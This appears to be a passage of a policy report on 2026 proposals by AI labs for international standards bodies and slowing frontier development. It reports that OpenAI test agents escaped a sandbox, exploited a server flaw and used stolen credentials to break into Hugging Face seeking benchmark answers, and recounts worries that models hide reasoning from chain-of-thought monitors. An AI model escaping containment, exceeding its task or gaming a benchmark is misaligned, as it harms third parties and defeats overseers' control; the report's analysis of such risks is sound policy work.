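Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits Altman with proposing an international forum. It would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. According to The Indian Express, he also told the G7 leaders that democratic governments, rather than AI companies, should decide how to govern the technology. The forum was weaker than the body OpenAI had described nine days earlier, because OpenAI's briefing on the forum did not include slowing development. A lab could satisfy most of what the briefing did include by lending experts and sharing information.

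The lunch produced no binding commitments. A more revealing event came five days earlier, when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a security concern. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide to comply, but kept negotiating with the Commerce Department. The company will evidently withdraw a product when a government with legal power over it orders it to. This is weaker evidence about whether it would give the same power to a foreign or international official.

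### Altman's article and the reply from Brookings

Altman expanded on his proposed forum in an article for the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), it would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others under American leadership. He now gave it the more ambitious role of acting as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and protecting them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. He cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as precedents.

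Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes this as using frontier models and markets as leverage. Ho and colleagues suggested a similar reward for members in 2023. It might work well on a country that wants to use frontier models but has no lab to build them, but it would work less well on OpenAI, which has little reason to fear losing access to its own models. To discipline the leading labs, governments would have to close their markets to them or pass laws against them. SiliconANGLE raised another difficulty, that outsiders can see very little of what happens inside the data centres where labs train their models.

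On the same day, the think tank Brookings replied to the executives' remarks at Évian in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), which recommended accepting their offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should help the companies write the standards, and the framework should be enforceable because companies could otherwise ignore it. Brookings suspected that the companies would prefer narrow technical standards, which would look like accountability but provide little of it.

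The precedents for Altman's forum came from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and countries that fall short risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets. After the 2008 financial crisis, international negotiators agreed on the Basel III rules for how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Banks don't join the committee that writes the rules, just as nuclear operators don't join the IAEA. So the forum could constrain OpenAI without its own police force, but it would need member governments willing to turn its standards into law and regulators able to apply them.

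Making the standards enforceable would not settle their purpose. Brookings was mostly concerned with competition, and wanted rules on access to computing power, openness to application developers, and audits of companies' conduct. A government could strictly enforce all of these rules without slowing any training runs.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published the third plan of the summer, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposed starting with an American standards body modeled on FINRA, which supervises the country's brokers. Industry would provide most of the body's funding, and the federal government would supervise it. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

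The body would decide which models counted as frontier models by scoring them on a regularly updated set of tests. Thresholds based on training costs, by contrast, miss equally capable models as training becomes cheaper. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its assessments worked, models from any country would have to pass them before being released in the United States. The labs would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to develop its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

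If the situation became serious enough, the body's work could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Hassabis did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, and a board with independent members might decide differently from the companies that paid for the body. The body could also coordinate a slowdown by persuasion alone.

The table compares the three plans. Amodei's entries come from his June essay, and Altman's come from SiliconANGLE's and Axios's accounts of his article.

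| | Altman, 1 July | Hassabis, 14 July | Amodei, 10 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main precedent | IAEA, with aviation and finance | FINRA | FAA |
| Who would run it | A US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others | An industry-funded US body under federal oversight | The US government, using an agency or approved private testers |
| Testing of models | To accepted international standards | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Compulsory from the start |
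| Main means of pressure | Access to frontier models and markets | Access to the US market | A legal power to block or reverse a release |
| Slowing development | The forum would guard against unsafe racing | The body could coordinate a slowdown | Tougher measures possible later |
| Reach beyond the US | Nations that take part and follow the rules | A starting point for shared standards | A coalition of democracies that denies chips to adversaries |

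Of the three, Amodei would give the government the most power over a finished model, and soonest. Hassabis went furthest in calling for slower development, though his wording was loose. Altman's plan was the only one to begin with an international body.

Hassabis also gave the clearest timetable. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted the body working within months, ideally before the end of the year, and that his talks with the Trump administration had been encouraging. Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella praised the plan, and Fortune (2026) also listed the heads of Block and Box as supporters. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted that three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped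 develop. The labs' most advanced request of the summer was therefore for a national self-regulatory body that might lead to international rules.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and attacked other companies. One was Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models and code. Another was Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

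OpenAI had been testing its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. It had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests for the test. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives OpenAI's account of what followed. The models found an unknown flaw in a server between them and the outside world, gained extra privileges and reached a machine with an internet connection. They then concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark, and used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into its live systems.

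OpenAI concluded that the models had been extremely focused on solving the benchmark. Amodei was more alarmed by how the agents had worked together. In September he wrote that a swarm of them had "essentially acted as a fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets nobody had asked them to, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own test. This is a problem for any international body that would depend on the labs to report their own accidents. However honest OpenAI was, it could not have reported the attack promptly, because it did not know that its agents were responsible. A regulator would have needed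 its own monitoring or direct contact with the victims.

Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company also deactivated the research model and cut off its researchers' access to it. OpenAI stopped some work at its own expense, without waiting for its competitors. But it did so after its own systems had failed, which is easier to justify to investors than stopping because of a risk that has not yet materialised. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires a pause in development. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

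### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies were close to automating AI research, that capabilities might exceed people's ability to control them, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

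The signatories asked for tools but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than pause now. According to The Decoder, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories from that day, lists 1,134 people. Of these, 533 (almost half) worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. The remaining 18 came from smaller labs and other companies. Google and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic does, so support among their staff was much lower than the raw numbers suggest. By early August, the total number of signatories had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

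The signatories included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, Pachocki and the chief research officer of OpenAI, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The Decoder's list of the most prominent names does not include Altman or Hassabis. But Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to word the statement. He also said that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". OpenAI therefore supported the request as a company, though the signatures committed only the individuals who signed.

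The signatories' comments show that they had agreed on little. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, preferred that the labs design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an explosion in machine intelligence to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on slowing the race together. Someone who signed for Schulman's reasons might well oppose an international regulator that Gao would welcome.

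The statement is better evidence about the companies than a speech by one chief executive. A lab whose chief scientist has publicly asked for a brake would find it more embarrassing to lobby against one, and its staff could object. Some employees may also have felt that signing was risky, since 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously. Even so, a company could endorse the whole statement and still wait for governments to finish the tools.

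### September: from tools to slowing down

Statements from senior people at the labs became more urgent in September. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Scaling means training models with increasing computing power.

Pachocki's reason was technical. OpenAI's main way of checking its models was to read their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company had avoided supervising this reasoning during training, so that models would have no incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But the method was becoming less reliable. Models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. They also mixed their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI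 did have to supervise those messages. Pachocki thought progress on alignment might not stay far enough ahead of progress in general intelligence, and OpenAI's automated researcher depends on the assumption that it will.

Pachocki expected and hoped that labs would slow down voluntarily until there were shared safety bars, or minimum levels of safety that a lab must reach before continuing. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. In the meantime, OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This commitment is stronger than Anthropic's June promise because it does not depend on rivals, although OpenAI alone would decide when withholding was needed. Pachocki said OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other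 way to stay at the frontier, but he did not think greatly accelerating such research was right for the field as a whole.

Three days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs turned some of this into policy proposals. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory American safety rules for the few labs that build the most capable systems. Abroad, OpenAI would argue for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, keeping humans in control and deciding when development should slow or stop. That could equally mean a single international body or a set of national regulators who read each other's reports.

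Lehane offered more on domestic regulation. He said OpenAI would immediately start working with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without the government, to supplement federal rules rather than replace them. He also endorsed four California bills, including two on independent safety assessors and AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane said it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. All four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature, so OpenAI avoided most of the political risk of supporting them.

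On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He had become convinced over the previous few months that the risks required more caution, and feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. WAM's *Anthropic CEO calls for slower AI development over risks to humans* (2026) explains that slowing would not mean halting all training. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if the labs used the time to work on alignment.

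Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) describes a plan in three parts:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access of the kind its employees have.
- The US government would consider waivers of antitrust law, which protects competition, so that American labs could coordinate and set safety standards.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American ones slowed down.

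Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators access without waiting for anyone else. It planned to provide them with desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops. According to AFP, they would check whether Anthropic followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. On the ladder, this falls between outside testing and full inspection, and it is the most concrete offer in the three labs' statements. It also resembles what CSET calls an instalment cost, because Anthropic has to keep accommodating the evaluators every day. But the access Amodei described was for checking and reporting, so Anthropic would keep the power to stop a training run.

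Altman and Musk both said publicly that they agreed with Amodei about pacing. Others in the industry had already lost patience with the companies. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, but evidently thought that supporting a future mechanism was not enough while his employer kept racing.

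### What changed after 2023

OpenAI's founders had wanted a regulator for systems they thought might conceivably arrive within ten years. By September 2026, the labs were describing a break-in and automated research that was already under way. These developments gave them a more immediate reason to want a way to slow development, and changed what it would need to do. A body that tests finished models may act too late if the danger comes from models a lab uses internally to build their successors. In that case, the body would have to examine training and research as they happened, which is more intrusive than most of what the labs proposed.

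The labs became clearer about wanting a power to slow development but less specific about who should hold it. OpenAI had asked for a single international authority in 2023, but by September 2026 Pachocki was content for auditors, national agencies or international bodies to enforce the safety bars, and Lehane asked for compatible approaches. The labs did not settle whether the power should go to an existing organisation or a new one, and the closest thing to a deadline was Hassabis's hope for an American body by the end of the year. None of them agreed that a foreign or international official could overrule its management. Even the member governments in Amodei's coalition would keep full authority over their own affairs.

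The other new request was for American leadership, which OpenAI's founders had not asked for in 2023. In the summer of 2026, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted the United States to set the terms, and Amodei wanted to deny China the chips that frontier models need. By September, he also hoped that Chinese companies would hold back while American ones slowed down.

Amodei could argue that these aims fit together, because a China short of chips would be less likely to win a race and so would have more reason to accept a slowdown. But his June essay also described the coalition as a way to "contain and outcompete" governments that remained committed to repression. Officials in Beijing who read that could reasonably conclude that a pause would keep China in second place, and refuse it. If they refused, the condition Anthropic set in June for its own pause would never be met, and the company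 would be free to continue.

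## Developers that have not asked for such a body

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body like the one Hassabis had proposed, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. If only those three slowed down, another developer would probably take the lead, so an agreement to slow frontier development also needs Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. The agreement would be easier to enforce with help from the companies that supply chips, rent out computing power and distribute models.

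### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the fullest case against central control of AI. In a *Wall Street Journal* column in the summer of 2026 and a longer Meta letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August, he wrote that he was surprised so many people developing AI talked of doom. He did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

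Zuckerberg thinks safety comes from a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business, and concludes that the safest future is one with many competing AI systems that check each other. He wants governments to be sceptical of any proposal that would centralise superintelligence.

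This is a good argument against merging the labs into a joint state project, but a weaker one against an inspectorate, which would own no models and could leave many competing labs in place. The lawyer example also works only if giving both sides the same tool leaves them evenly matched, which may not be true of biological weapons.

Zuckerberg also objects to delay. He wrote that a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk, because even a two-month advantage is very valuable. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg says U.S. should accelerate AI development, not restrict it* reports that when the Trump administration was setting up a voluntary 30-day review of new models, he said 30 or 60 days was a meaningful amount of time in such a fast-moving field.

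He would rather have labs lend the government engineers and give it intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials would then see a model earlier than in a test just before release. But he wants them to use the extra time to secure critical systems, and he did not propose letting them stop the training. Inside Meta, he promised that the independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. He suggested that an industry-wide version would help too. He acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, so its directors may find it hard to overrule him.

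After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Zuckerberg replied that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) adds that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," Zuckerberg wrote. That is a fair criticism of rivals who will restrain themselves only if everyone else does.

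His August letter undermines the reply, however, because it says that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. If so, a lab that slows down for safety loses ground, and its own incentives may not be enough. Zuckerberg proposed that Meta and others build enough computing capacity to keep up with self-improvement while using most of it to serve people. He also accepted that labs should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behaviour. Meta might therefore join a coordinated response to visible harm, but the purpose of pacing is to act before harm appears.

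Meta also has a commercial reason to oppose a speed limit. Platformer observed that Zuckerberg's policy proposals closely match the company's interests, and Mint points out that a limit on everyone's speed could lock in the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta might more readily accept a limit on only the world's best system, since it could then catch up. But it has resisted milder rules, including the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which it refused to sign.

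Some of Meta's senior scientists take a different view. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. In comments that akrolsmir copied from the statement's website, he wrote that society might not be ready for the current rate of progress, and that labs were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that any pacing system had to be international, because no single lab or country could slow the frontier while everyone else raced towards it. Ullas Gargi, a Meta engineer, cited as a model the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

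Time noted that nobody from Meta signed the 2023 statement by leading researchers on the risk of extinction from AI. The 62 Meta signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are a real change in what the company's staff will say publicly, though they come from a tiny share of its workforce. The disagreement with Zuckerberg is also narrower than the signatures suggest, since Song called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. Zhao could help persuade Zuckerberg to join an international body, but he signed only for himself.

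### xAI

Elon Musk has endorsed a slowdown, but the conduct of his company xAI, now part of SpaceX, does little to support one. Musk wrote "Dario is right" on the day Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

Musk had taken this position before, in March 2023, when he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He founded xAI the same year to build such systems himself. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that other frontier labs normally publish at launch, and added one some weeks later.

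These facts do not prove that Musk was insincere, since someone can want everybody to stop and still race as long as nobody does. Anthropic's position is roughly the same, but Anthropic has described conditions for a pause and offered outside evaluators continuing access, while Musk's three words committed him to nothing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, thezvi noted that SpaceX was the one lab whose staff were conspicuously missing from the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". Until xAI accepts some control that it would prefer to avoid, Musk's support is poor evidence that it would join.

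### The open-weights letter

Other developers' main public intervention in the summer of 2026 was about the narrower question of whether governments should restrict open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Users of a closed model, such as Claude, can only send requests to computers that the developer controls.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outperformed leading American models on some benchmarks. American officials and executives were considering whether to restrict access to Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could impose sanctions if they were, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*,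 which reprints a CNBC report.

Microsoft led the response, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The signatories argued that open weights let universities and small companies use advanced AI without training it themselves, and protect customers from being locked into one supplier. They thought open models could also be safer, because many outsiders can look for faults in them, while a few closed models would be single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

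The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

At first, 25 companies signed the letter. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two labs as sharing a position that set them against researchers and start-ups who wanted broad access. But Altman said he was glad to see the letter, and within days both OpenAI and Google had signed. By 3 August, it had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX, Mistral, Hugging Face and Cohere. Cohere's chief executive later accused the dominant American labs of forming a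 "cartel".

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) said Anthropic had become the most prominent holdout. Amodei published his reasons on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widened access and helped competition, and said Anthropic had never advocated banning them. But he disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that attackers would benefit more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

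Amodei wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release. The tests would show how dangerous open models were. He said the requirement would work only if it were global, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because it was in China's interest too.

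Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to sign, because it sells access to closed models and free alternatives threaten that business. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thought that more scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this had never been his aim. Mandatory testing could still favour companies that can afford it, although he supported exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

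Signing the letter is not evidence that a company would refuse to join an international body. The letter addressed American policy, and OpenAI and Google signed it while also asking for shared standards and ways to slow down. A conflict would arise if the body could forbid the release of weights, because the signatories would have to decide whether that restriction was premature.

### Cloud companies, Mistral and Hugging Face

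Microsoft has supported American safeguards besides the standards body that Nadella praised. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, joined Altman and Amodei in asking Congress to require screening of sales of synthetic materials that could be used to make biological weapons. This requirement would place little burden on AI developers, since it would fall mostly on the companies that sell the materials.

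Amazon and Mistral signed the open-weights letter as companies. Neither signed "Pacing the Frontier" as a company, though individuals from both did. Its signatories include an Amazon employee, and Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* mentions signatories from Mistral. These signatures don't establish how either company would respond to an international body.

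Microsoft and Amazon also matter because they rent out computing power. An international body could require cloud companies to report large training runs on their machines, whatever the companies' views on AI risk. Mistral is French, so its obligations would depend mainly on France and the European Union.

Hugging Face distributes other developers' models and does not compete at the frontier, but it has made the most prominent case for openness at an international institution. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September, alongside Altman and Amodei. According to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026), he argued that attacks may increasingly come from proprietary systems built out of public view, while defenders rely on open tools that they can afford and run privately.

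He could draw on experience at his company, Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model was no use because its guardrails did not distinguish defence from attack. They then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and contained the attack quickly.

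This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need models without a distant company's restrictions, but weaker evidence that everyone should have such models. A lab could give verified defenders special access to a closed model, though it might not be able to do so during an attack. Delangue's argument is also compatible with an international body that limits the most dangerous training runs but does not restrict models like GLM 5.2.

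### Nvidia

Nvidia supplies the chips that most AI developers depend on, so its sales records, and perhaps changes to its products, would help an international body find large training runs. Two days after Amodei's essay in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Los Angeles that the warnings behind the calls for a slowdown were "irresponsible". President Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage, and Huang thanked Trump for "seeing through" the warnings. CNA describes Huang as an informal adviser to Trump.

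Huang had supported the open-weights letter in July, arguing that open models strengthen security and that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). His company also stands to gain from open models, which could speed up AI adoption around the world and so raise chip sales (Shepard, 2026). A slowdown at the frontier might reduce those sales, although customers would still need chips to run existing models.

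Nvidia can be useful to a body enforcing a rule even if the company disagrees with that rule. The American government already restricts which chips Nvidia may export, and could require it to report its buyers. Huang's opposition matters more because he might persuade the government not to create the body.

### The Chinese developers

The best-known promises by Chinese developers are national ones. In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance, an industry group with close ties to the Chinese government, coordinated safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their systems. Zhipu had also signed international commitments alongside Western labs at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

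The Chinese commitments are voluntary and rank low on the ladder of participation. A company could keep all of them without admitting a foreign inspector or accepting an order to stop. An international body could still build on them, because Chinese and Western labs already describe safety testing in similar terms.

Some Chinese developers have since published more about safety. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a framework for managing severe risks, with thresholds that should trigger stronger precautions. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which appeared in *Nature* that September, included safety evaluations and a warning that others could remove a public model's protections by training it further. The American companies conceded much the same in their letter.

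Leaders of Chinese companies have also warned of AI's dangers. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies would then have to defend society. He was asking companies to behave responsibly, not calling for an authority over them.

In 2026 these Chinese companies had little reason to welcome an American-led body. Bessent was threatening sanctions, and Amodei wanted to deny China both powerful chips and the ability to distil American models. A Chinese lab could reasonably suspect that any standards the Americans wrote would serve the same purpose. Beijing would also have more say than the companies over whether they took part, and it has its own proposals for governing AI. The companies' safety commitments are therefore better evidence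 of what they could do under an agreement than of whether they would join one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When the American government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, the company switched them off everywhere. No company could do that with Kimi K3, because other people hold copies that its developer cannot withdraw, update with new safeguards or monitor. If an international body discovered a danger after release, nobody could carry out an order to withdraw or fix every copy.

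A regulator could approve a closed model provisionally and watch how people use it, but it would have only one chance to judge an open model, before release. It would probably demand more proof of safety for open models, and a developer whose business depends on publishing weights would have more to lose by accepting its authority.

Publishing a model's weights is less of an obstacle to an order to slow training. A lab trains a model on its own or rented machines before releasing it, and inspectors could examine those machines whether or not the lab planned to publish the weights. Moonshot could obey such an order as easily as OpenAI could. But during a pause, people who already had a released model could keep modifying it on smaller machines that inspectors might not be watching.

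A common reply is that open models trail the frontier by some months, so the most dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models, which a body can control. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The lag gives defenders warning. If a closed model learned to find a serious class of software flaw in January and open models could do the same in July, defenders would have six months to repair the most important systems.

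A six-month lag between the best closed models and open ones would not be enough time to prepare for every danger. If a defence against a new virus takes years to develop, the open model would arrive long before the defence was ready. Lagging behind also doesn't make an open model safe, because closed models keep improving. An open model released next year could be six months behind and still be more capable than today's best closed model.

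A slowdown would also shrink the lag. If the closed labs stopped in January and the open developers carried on at their old pace, the open developers would catch up in July and could then take the lead. But developers who rely on distillation, which means learning from the leaders' models, would lose their best source of improvement when the leaders stopped. Amodei believes that distillation alone cannot give China equal or superior capabilities. If he is right, the followers might slow down as they approached the frontier, but it would still be very risky to count on that during a pause of a year or more.

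The lag therefore gives an international body time to act but does not remove the need for open developers to take part. They could join and still publish their weaker models, keeping the strongest closed until tests showed that release was safe. Meta has already been selective in this way for its own reasons. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said the company would have to be careful about what it made open (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, 2025). A year later he announced that Meta would resume releasing some open models, beginning with Muse Glimmer (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

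## Whether the labs kept their earlier promises

The frontier labs have made safety promises to governments since 2023, and their record on those promises is a better guide to how they would treat an international body than their speeches about one. Companies made the most important pledges to the White House in 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit later that year, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. All were voluntary, so outsiders have had to do most of the checking.

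Checking a promise starts with its exact wording, because companies tend to overstate their promises in press releases. The next steps are to find the deadline, without which a company can't be shown to be late, and to identify who can see whether the company kept the promise. The last step is to look for the result.

The Seoul pledges, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, show why judging whether a promise was kept starts with its wording and deadline. Companies promised to invest in cybersecurity. They also promised to publish, before the next summit, a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Almost any spending would satisfy the cybersecurity promise, which had no deadline, and only a company's own staff could see what the money bought. Anyone could check whether a company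 had published its framework. Unfortunately, the framework promise is also less useful, because a document doesn't prevent theft the way good security does.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

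The July 2023 version of the White House pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a lab could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without being bound by them. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Companies were to start following the pledges immediately and continue until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House set up no way to monitor whether they did.

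In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the monitoring themselves, turning the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledges' own words and scoring all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion and attributed much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the pledges.

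The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%. Apple, which signed last and so had the least time to comply, scored lowest with 13%.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 of 16 |
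| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Test for every type of risk the pledge listed | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |

The promises at the top of the table required almost no sacrifice. A company that sells a model wants customers to know what the model can do, and all 16 companies earned the point for a forum by joining a government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let officials test their models directly.

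Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%; the individual scores fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two points out of three, and the other two companies scored less.

A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the signatories had never promised to publish how they kept their commitments, and a lab has good reason not to describe its defences. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

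Some of the scoring was generous. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on marking such content. Meta earned a point for working with charities to protect children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed any company's behaviour. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the pledges better. If so, OpenAI earned part of its 83% for things it would have done anyway.

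### Bletchley and government testing

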